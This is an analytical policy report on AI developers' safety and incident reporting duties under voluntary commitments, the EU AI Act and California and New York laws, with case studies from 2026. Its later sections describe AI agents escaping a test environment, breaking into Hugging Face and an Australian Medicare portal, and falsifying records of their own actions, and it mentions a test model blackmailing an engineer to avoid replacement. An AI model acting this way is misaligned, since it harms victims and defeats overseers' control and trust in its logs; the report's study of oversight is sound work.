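At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would each publish a safety framework, setting thresholds for intolerable risk and explaining what they would do if a model reached them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

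Twenty companies eventually signed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them had not published a framework by late 2025, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). The deadline may still have helped, because companies announced more than half of the existing frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Anyone could check the list of signatories after the deadline and see who had failed to publish. The Hiroshima framework has no list of developers that ought to report.

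A published framework may still commit a company to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, using standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found low scores, which they accept may be natural in such a young field. A more serious problem is that many commitments were too vague for outsiders to check whether the company had kept them, even though they can easily check whether it has published a framework.

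In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for severe risks and to be more open about what the models can do. These promises resemble the Seoul commitments, but the companies made them to a domestic body, and foreign governments have no agreed way to ask whether the companies have kept them.

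### Scoring developers on what they disclose

Researchers can make some of the comparisons that the OECD avoids. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the effects of a model after release. The average score was just under 41 points. IBM received 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney received 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and how people use their models.

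The average had been 58 in 2024. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all scored lower than the year before, with drops ranging from 2 points for Amazon to 37 for Mistral. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had once provided. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations to train its model, but no longer disclosed the figure in 2025.

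The pattern fits the example in which publishing has a cost. The three most open companies sell mainly to other businesses, which are more likely to ask questions before signing a contract. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the bottom of the index but gain little from being near the top.

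*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined eight commitments that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The government set up no system for monitoring them. The paper divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. On average, companies satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI had the highest score, 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, had the lowest, 13 percent.

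Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Some of those companies largely don't develop models, and others may have good security but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. The scores are therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do, especially for security.

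Newer ratings also differ widely between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Two of the three, xAI and Mistral, had signed the Seoul commitments. The institute campaigns for stricter controls on AI, so its grades partly reflect its view of good practice.

### Late and missing model reports

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public on 25 March 2025 in what it called an experimental release. It published a model card, a short form of system card, about three weeks later, when people were already using the model. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model.

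Both companies had promised the White House that they would report publicly on their models' capabilities and safety. Wang and colleagues report that when eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House applied the commitments to models more powerful than each company's best existing model. OpenAI could reasonably argue that GPT-4.1 didn't qualify. Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but the commitments had no clear deadline for reports. A developer can exploit such gaps to omit or delay reports, even if everything it publishes is correct. An agreement between A and B would need to define "release" and cover models that developers never release.

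### How much AI research is automated

Outsiders cannot measure how much of a company's research AI models perform. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, though humans still supervise this work. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

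OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern." It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The two announcements don't show which company has automated more, because Anthropic gives a share of all its research work, while OpenAI describes what a system can do.

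Even a single company's figure depends on how it counts. If a model leads 26 two-hour tasks and people lead 74 ten-hour tasks, the model's share is 26 percent by number of tasks but only about 7 percent by hours. Both figures are correct, so a company could report the higher one to impress investors or the lower one to reassure regulators.

If a developer reports nothing about its automation, outsiders also can't treat that as bad news, because the developer may never have measured it. To know whether B's developers were about to speed up their research, A would need an agreed definition, the same method every year and someone with access to the work records. Without these, a sudden rise in reported automation might reflect a change in method. Anthropic's figures are still a useful first attempt because they show what a developer could be asked to measure.

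### The case for voluntary reports

Governments can set up voluntary reporting quickly. The OECD published its first Hiroshima reports less than two years after the summit, whereas the parties to the BWC still hadn't agreed how to verify that treaty 50 years after it took effect. Developers also understand new risks sooner than most officials, and can start reporting on them before anyone has written a rule. In September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing cases where its models had behaved in unintended ways, when the industry had no common standard.

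Some voluntary reports include admissions that are hard to explain as advertising. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model was given information that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version, it tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 percent of runs. When OpenAI introduced its disclosure framework, its head of alignment research (making AI systems act as people intend) said the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

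Such admissions are more credible than a company's praise of itself, though a company may gain something from looking candid or from suggesting that its models are powerful. They also don't show what the company found but left out. The company decides when to disclose an incident. In October 2026, OpenAI promised Singapore that it would alert affected organizations once it was confident an incident had occurred, but it did not commit to a deadline (The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*).

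Preparing a report can also change how a company works. Several participants told the OECD that completing the Hiroshima questionnaire had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams.

In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organization, compared the second Hiroshima questionnaire with the European Union's AI law and its code of practice. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, 80 percent of the questions refer to requirements that the European rules cover, and 58 percent of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partly. A company writing its Hiroshima report can therefore reuse evidence it has prepared for European regulators. Legislators elsewhere could start from questions that companies have already answered in public, and add the checks and penalties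 that the OECD's framework lacks.

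## Reports that AI developers owe governments by law

Developers can file a vague Hiroshima report, or none at all, without breaking any law, but three newer laws back their reporting requirements with penalties. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The other two are California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

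The EU's rules are the most relevant to an international agreement, because many of the companies they cover are foreign. In the example of states A and B, a developer in B reports to B's government, which then reports to A. An American company that sells its models in Europe reports directly to the EU rather than through the US government. The EU has leverage over foreign companies because they want to sell in its market, and in serious cases the Commission can have a model withdrawn.

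### The three laws compared

The AI Act states its duties briefly, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes them in detail for general-purpose AI (GPAI). According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the act. The table's EU column combines the act and the code. The American columns are based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended text of the RAISE Act.

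| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models on the EU market that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Regular reports | A detailed report on each model, with updates | A public safety framework, a public report on each new model, and summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts every two years |
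| Recipient of confidential reports | AI Office, and national authorities for some incidents | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
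| What stays confidential | Trade secrets and source code | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the European Commission is reviewing it. Both state laws count later fine-tuning toward the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting a run into stages.

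Developers must normally summarize the risks of internal use every three months. California lets them choose another reasonable schedule themselves, but New York's office must agree to any change. New York will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed their statements, so outsiders can see which ones haven't.

Both states also give legal force to some of what developers say voluntarily. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. Either state can also fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. But a developer can still write a vague framework, and it can weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

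### Which incidents count

New York's 72 hours look strict next to California's 15 days, a contrast that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) emphasizes. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline, though, and the two states share a narrow one. A developer has to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
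- A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm. The laws define such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

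As worded, neither law requires a developer to report that spies copied a frontier model's weights if nobody was hurt. The developer also doesn't have to report that its agent broke into a hospital's computers if no patient was harmed and the damage was modest, unless the agent also deceived the developer. Under the EU's code, both events could count as serious incidents. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists weight theft and cyberattacks among the major security breaches that developers must report, and the code gives them five days to do so.

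The EU also asks for more detail than California and New York, which ask for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. The EU's code also covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events and a root cause analysis that includes the model's outputs. The developer then has to send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025).

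### What the AI Office receives

The act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes the 10²⁵ threshold or the developer learns that it will. This is fairly close to the advance notice that A and B promised each other, but it covers only models meant for the EU market.

Under the code, a developer must also give the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time it puts a model on the market. The report justifies the developer's view that the model's risks are acceptable and gives all the test results needed to understand those risks. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can read what the model did. The developer draws the samples itself, but the AI Office can ask for more.

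Some of the contents would interest A even more. The developer must report how it has used the model to develop or evaluate other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including by using AI. It must also report changes that affect risk more widely, such as a new technique for spreading a training run over distant sites. A could use reports of such techniques to decide how small a data center must be for its monitors to safely ignore it.

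The code requires developers to update the report when something, such as a near miss, undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. They must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model hasn't changed.

The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and France's Mistral, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. When the Commission first published the list in August 2025, it also included Amazon and IBM. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta had refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was listed. A Chinese developer that sells a model in Europe has the same legal duties as OpenAI, and publishing the weights under an open license doesn't exempt it from the duties for models with systemic risk.

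### Requests for information since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the act, it can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, with access to the source code if necessary. Article 101 allows fines for refusing access and for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

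Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set asked about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but they included some of the most advanced developers. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests.

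In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received information requests from the EU AI Office. AI agents from both companies had broken into outside organizations during tests that summer. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

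On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that requests for information are always the first step and that the Commission can also open investigations.

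Her remarks suggest that a legal duty produces reports, since the companies filed them, but also show that a regulator can receive reports for months without being able to count the incidents.

### When it pays to report

An incident report can cost a company a good deal. It may worry customers, delay a release or invite lawsuits. A company that cares only about money will report if this cost, C, is lower than the penalty for silence, F, multiplied by the probability of getting caught, p:

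C < p × F

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, so that its maximum EU fine is €1.2 billion. If reporting would cost it €200 million, it reports only if

p > 200 / 1,200, or about 17 percent

A developer that gets caught will probably lose the €200 million as well, because its customers will find out anyway. The condition then becomes C < p × (F + C), and the developer reports if p is above 200 / 1,400, or about 14 percent.

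The actual fine could be below the maximum, because the Commission has to consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce the fine. If the developer expects to pay €120 million, a tenth of the maximum, it will report only if its chance of getting caught is at least about 63 percent.

Under California's $1 million cap, the penalty alone can't make reporting worthwhile if reporting costs $200 million, even if the developer is certain to get caught. With lost customers included, the developer would still need to be about 99.5 percent sure of getting caught for reporting to be worthwhile. At a 17 percent chance, a $1 million penalty justifies spending at most $170,000 to comply. New York's $3 million penalty for repeat violations raises that to $510,000.

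The state laws can still work where reporting does a developer little harm. A confidential report does much less harm than a public one because customers and rivals don't see it, so confidentiality partly makes up for a low penalty. But it also means that outsiders learn less. Both states plan to publish only anonymous totals of the incidents they review, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

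*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how a regulator can encourage reports without raising the maximum fine. Suppose a company has broken a rule and has a 10 percent chance of being caught and fined €1.2 billion, so its expected fine is €120 million. If the fine for companies that confess is slightly less than €120 million, this company will confess. Breaking the rule becomes hardly any more attractive, and the regulator saves the cost of investigating companies that confess. Article 101 sets no such discount, so a developer whose incident report reveals a violation can't know in advance whether the Commission will reduce its fine for reporting.

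The model assumes that a company knows what it has done, but a developer whose agents act on their own may not. Virkkunen said that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. A fine for failing to report can discourage a developer from looking for incidents, because California's deadline runs from the day it discovers one, and New York's from the day it has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. The EU's code reduces this problem a little by requiring developers to search police and media reports, among other sources, for incidents involving their models.

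### Employees who can contradict a report

Employees raise the chance of getting caught. Suppose a regulator has a 10 percent chance of discovering a hidden incident by itself, and five employees know about it. If each has a 1 percent chance of telling the regulator, independently of the others, the total chance of detection is

1 − 0.9 × 0.99⁵, or about 14 percent

If legal protection raises each employee's chance to 3 percent, the total chance rises to about 23 percent. That would be enough to make the developer report in the simple version of the European example, which required a 17 percent chance.

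SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation.

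An engineer who learns of an incident by chance but has no responsibility for such risks has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees in New York also have to rely on their state's general law.

SB 53's special protection for whistleblowers doesn't list foreign governments among the authorities an employee may tell. An employee in California who tells the EU's AI Office about a false Model Report therefore takes a bigger risk than one who tells the state attorney general. The EU's code describes not retaliating against people who inform the authorities as an example of a healthy risk culture, not as a firm commitment. The EU's whistleblower law also covers violations of the AI Act, but a European court would have difficulty helping someone who lost a job in California.

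The AI Office has nevertheless set up a whistleblower tool, as Mätzler notes. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) also invites businesses that build products on a developer's model to report suspected violations to the Office. These businesses resemble the exporters who watch foreign markets for the WTO's members, since they use the model daily and lose money if its developer has misinformed them. But like other customers, they see little of what happens inside the developer.

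### What stays out of Brussels' sight

The EU AI Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Some lawyers conclude that the act doesn't cover models that cause harm during testing. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply to the test itself but do apply if a model escapes and affects the European market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The courts may have to decide. Even on the Commission's reading, a developer could keep a powerful model for its own research without reporting it to the Commission, as long as nothing went visibly wrong.

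Articles 91 and 92 let the AI Office demand documents and test a model, but they don't mention entering a developer's offices or reading its logs on site. The Office can check whether a model on sale behaves as the Model Report describes, but it is much less likely to discover that a developer left out a test with worrying results.

The effect of a threatened fine also depends on the developer's business in Europe. A developer with large European sales has a strong reason to cooperate, while one with no staff, property or customers there could ignore the fine.

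### Blocking a report or vouching for it

The code requires developers to submit Model Reports unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. A home government could therefore keep information from the AI Office by classifying it. Tests of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon are an obvious candidate, because American law already makes much of that knowledge secret. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official permission. It is debatable whether the AI Office is such a body, but a developer that doesn't want to answer the office's questions could use the law as an excuse.

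The US government has so far used political pressure. In February 2025, Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening regulation of American technology companies. Later that month, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign fines and regulations he considered unfair to these companies. In April, the American mission to the EU objected to the draft code, Bloomberg reported. In August, Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries with digital regulations that he said discriminated against American companies.

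Such threats can weaken the law even if the Commission never formally gives in. Suppose the developer in the example thinks there is an even chance that the Commission will drop a fine to avoid a trade dispute. Its expected penalty halves, so it would report only if its chance of getting caught were at least 33 percent, up from 17 percent.

The federal government is also at odds with the states. The National Law Review reports that Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override one, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. It also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so developers could leave military work out of their reports to California.

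A home government could instead make a developer's report more believable. If American officials had tested the same model, they could tell the AI Office whether their results matched the developer's. Regulators could also compare what a developer tells each of them, much as the IAEA compares the buyer's and the seller's accounts of a uranium shipment. A developer might describe its internal use of a model differently to California and the AI Office, and neither would notice unless they exchanged reports. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government and state agencies but doesn't mention foreign regulators. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign regulators.

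If A and B were rivals, B's confirmation that a developer's report was accurate would be weaker evidence, because A would have to consider that B might be protecting the company or hiding a project of its own. A report that A's own regulator had obtained from the developer, under threat of losing access to A's market, might be better evidence than the same report with B's endorsement.

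## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026, AI agents that developers were training or testing broke into outside organizations' systems. No international inspectorate was monitoring this work, so these incidents test whether self-reporting works when the news is bad for the company that has to report it. Australia's government learned of one incident from an email that OpenAI sent to a public inbox 83 days after the event.

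The table shows who knew what and when. The last three rows are based on press accounts, which give less detail about when the victims found out. A dash marks a missing date.

| Event | When the developer knew | When the victim or government knew | When the public knew | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July, after earlier warning signs | Intrusion by 13 July, source on 20 July | Intrusion on 16 July, source on 21 July | Hugging Face |
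| OpenAI agent breaks into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI sent an email on 10 September, and the agency read it on 11 September | Late September | OpenAI in private, the Australian government in public |
| OpenAI model uses someone's access key without permission | 25 May | – | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic incidents in tests dating back to April | By 30 July | – | 30 July, with more in September | Anthropic |
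| Meta incident | By 5 August | – | 5 August | Meta |
| Google incidents in May | By September | – | September | Journalists |

According to the Indian Express, Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also reported such incidents months after they happened. Google confirmed its incidents only after a press report.

### Two companies with half the evidence each

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network over a weekend. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion itself and informed law enforcement, but did not know which model the attacker had used, so in Dai's terms it could see the harm but not its source.

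The attackers were agents that had escaped from an environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, nothing at that point connected the alert with Hugging Face.

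On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and said its own investigation had found an OpenAI address and the account on the outside service. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its models were probably responsible and told the public the next day, five days after Hugging Face had gone public (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

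Once the two companies compared evidence, they connected the attack with OpenAI in about a day. It helped that they already did business with each other. Companies without such ties would need a clearinghouse more to match their reports.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thanked Hugging Face for its "partnership." The National (2026) reports that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the announcement a masterclass in marketing, because in her view Hugging Face had caught an intruder that turned out to be OpenAI. She has a point about who detected the attack. Hugging Face had also gone to law enforcement and had OpenAI's address in its records, so the source might well have become known anyway. OpenAI deserves some credit for identifying itself quickly once it knew, but it could not easily have avoided disclosing its role.

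### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble almost two months earlier. On 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system. The responders took the system offline and made some repairs. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

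OpenAI wrote that the significance of the agents' messages had not been apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. It also acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

It is therefore hard to give one date for when OpenAI "knew." Some employees knew in May that agents were getting around their restrictions, but apparently nobody knew before 20 July that the agents had broken into Hugging Face. A law whose deadline runs from discovery, like California's, has to specify whose knowledge counts and how much they must know.

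The first person to notice an incident may also work outside the company that developed the model. OpenAI disclosed on 5 August that an outside testing company, Irregular, had mistakenly connected a test to the internet. A model then attacked a real website with the same name as the test's fictional target, according to the post quoted by Willison (2026). A reporting rule for developers would miss such a case if the testing company didn't tell anyone.

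OpenAI's early reports of the Hugging Face attack were incomplete. By the end of July, it had found that the agents had reached more outside organizations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). It later added that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and Hugging Face also amended its own report. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such changes are not a failure of reporting as long as each correction is dated. That seems right, because a company whose first report had to be complete and correct would report much later.

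### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the attack. Two came from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own report.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. It took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

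OpenAI set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the researchers. The investigation therefore excluded the warning in May, OpenAI's response to the attack, and the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from the published findings. The researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work, and they said that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They couldn't run the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

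The investigation therefore gives good independent evidence of what the agents did, but almost none of when OpenAI's staff learned of it. Outsiders must rely on OpenAI's own account for the dates in May, June and early July, though those dates are fairly believable because they embarrass the company.

The researchers checked whether their records were complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI provided a broader set of almost 1,200, which overlapped with the first. The researchers then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had written it. They estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, although parts of many records were missing.

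This resembles the nuclear inspectors' sampling of containers and has the same limitation. The researchers drew the messages from an archive that OpenAI had supplied, but the agents had also communicated elsewhere. The researchers looked for signs of this other communication in the agents' records and believed it was a small share of the total.

The researchers were more worried about the analysis. Three people couldn't read so much material in six days, so they left much of it to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

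In roughly 7 percent of the records, the agents had falsified part of the account of their own actions. All the cases the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot. But many proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on developers' logs, and mostly address the risk that a developer or a government might alter them. A monitor may also have to consider whether the AI system altered them.

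METR also disclosed that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. Still, an investigator who needs the company's permission to return is in a weaker position than an inspector with a right of entry. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search training data for similar behavior.

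### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice the breach.

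OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its earlier tests and training runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) explains that the Hugging Face attack prompted this review. Hugging Face could see the harm done to it, which helped to uncover a breach that the victim had missed.

The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case on 23 November, after a senator requested them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from these documents. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's address for public tips about security flaws. The agency's staff read the email about 35 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's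 AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September.

It took 92 days for the news to get from the portal to the prime minister's office:

- For up to 54 days, nobody had noticed the breach.
- For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew and did not tell Australia.
- For 9 days, the news was making its way through the Australian government.

Each delay needs a different remedy. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the 29 days. To shorten the 54 days, OpenAI would have had to search its records sooner or watch its agents more closely while they worked. Australia was responsible for the last nine days, and a single office that receives such reports around the clock could have prevented most of that delay.

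The documents also show that a government can have its own reasons to keep an incident quiet. On 18 September, a ministerial staffer read that OpenAI had just published six other incidents and asked whether Medicare would be next. The agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. He had some reason for caution because his team was still checking what the agent had done, but the portal had been offline for three days, so publicity could no longer help other attackers get in that way. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in late September.

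### What the Australian inquiry established

On 6 October, a parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology. Kwon agreed with the committee's suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This was the most important point for a treaty on AI, because Australia had depended entirely on a foreign company to find and report the breach.

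The hearing also revealed that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. In Australia, the agents had accessed data, some of it nonpublic, on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon said that OpenAI had found no other incidents involving Australian websites. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that his company had searched for unauthorized contact with Australian government systems and found none. The committee could not have confirmed either statement without access to the companies' records.

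Unlike state A in the example, Australia heard directly from the developer, in an email to a technical inbox at one agency. The US government was poorly placed to warn Australia because no reliable system gave it the information. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose this kind of incident. OpenAI said that month that it was still working on proposals for reporting incidents to the US government.

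Both companies told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering. The EU already has it, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it works. On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had hijacked. The Commission would not say when the report had arrived, so the public couldn't judge whether OpenAI had met the legal deadline.

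### Why developers waited

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had wanted more of the facts before contacting those affected. He now thinks it is better to inform them early, even with partial information. The Hugging Face case supports his view, because the victim had some of the facts OpenAI lacked. Uncertainty is a better reason to delay a public announcement, which can harm people if it is wrong, than to delay a private warning to the organization whose system is vulnerable.

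OpenAI had a less pressing reason for delaying public reports. It had often waited to combine several incidents in one publication or add them to the system card for a new model. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal." When OpenAI disclosed the six incidents on 16 September, it had known about some of them since 25 May, 114 days earlier, according to the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

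OpenAI's new disclosure framework, introduced the same day, gives the company six business days to publish simple cases and 12 to publish those that need a minor investigation. Larger investigations can take longer, especially if they involve third parties, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. So the incidents that matter most to other governments are likely to fall outside the deadlines. Kwon's promise to notify affected parties immediately would partly make up for this, but OpenAI can change both the promise and the framework at any time.

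The six incidents did not include the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had documented it by 12 August. The list was therefore incomplete, even if all six reports were correct. The omission was defensible in this case, because Services Australia had learned of the breach only days earlier. But readers of the September reports could not have known that a more serious incident was missing.

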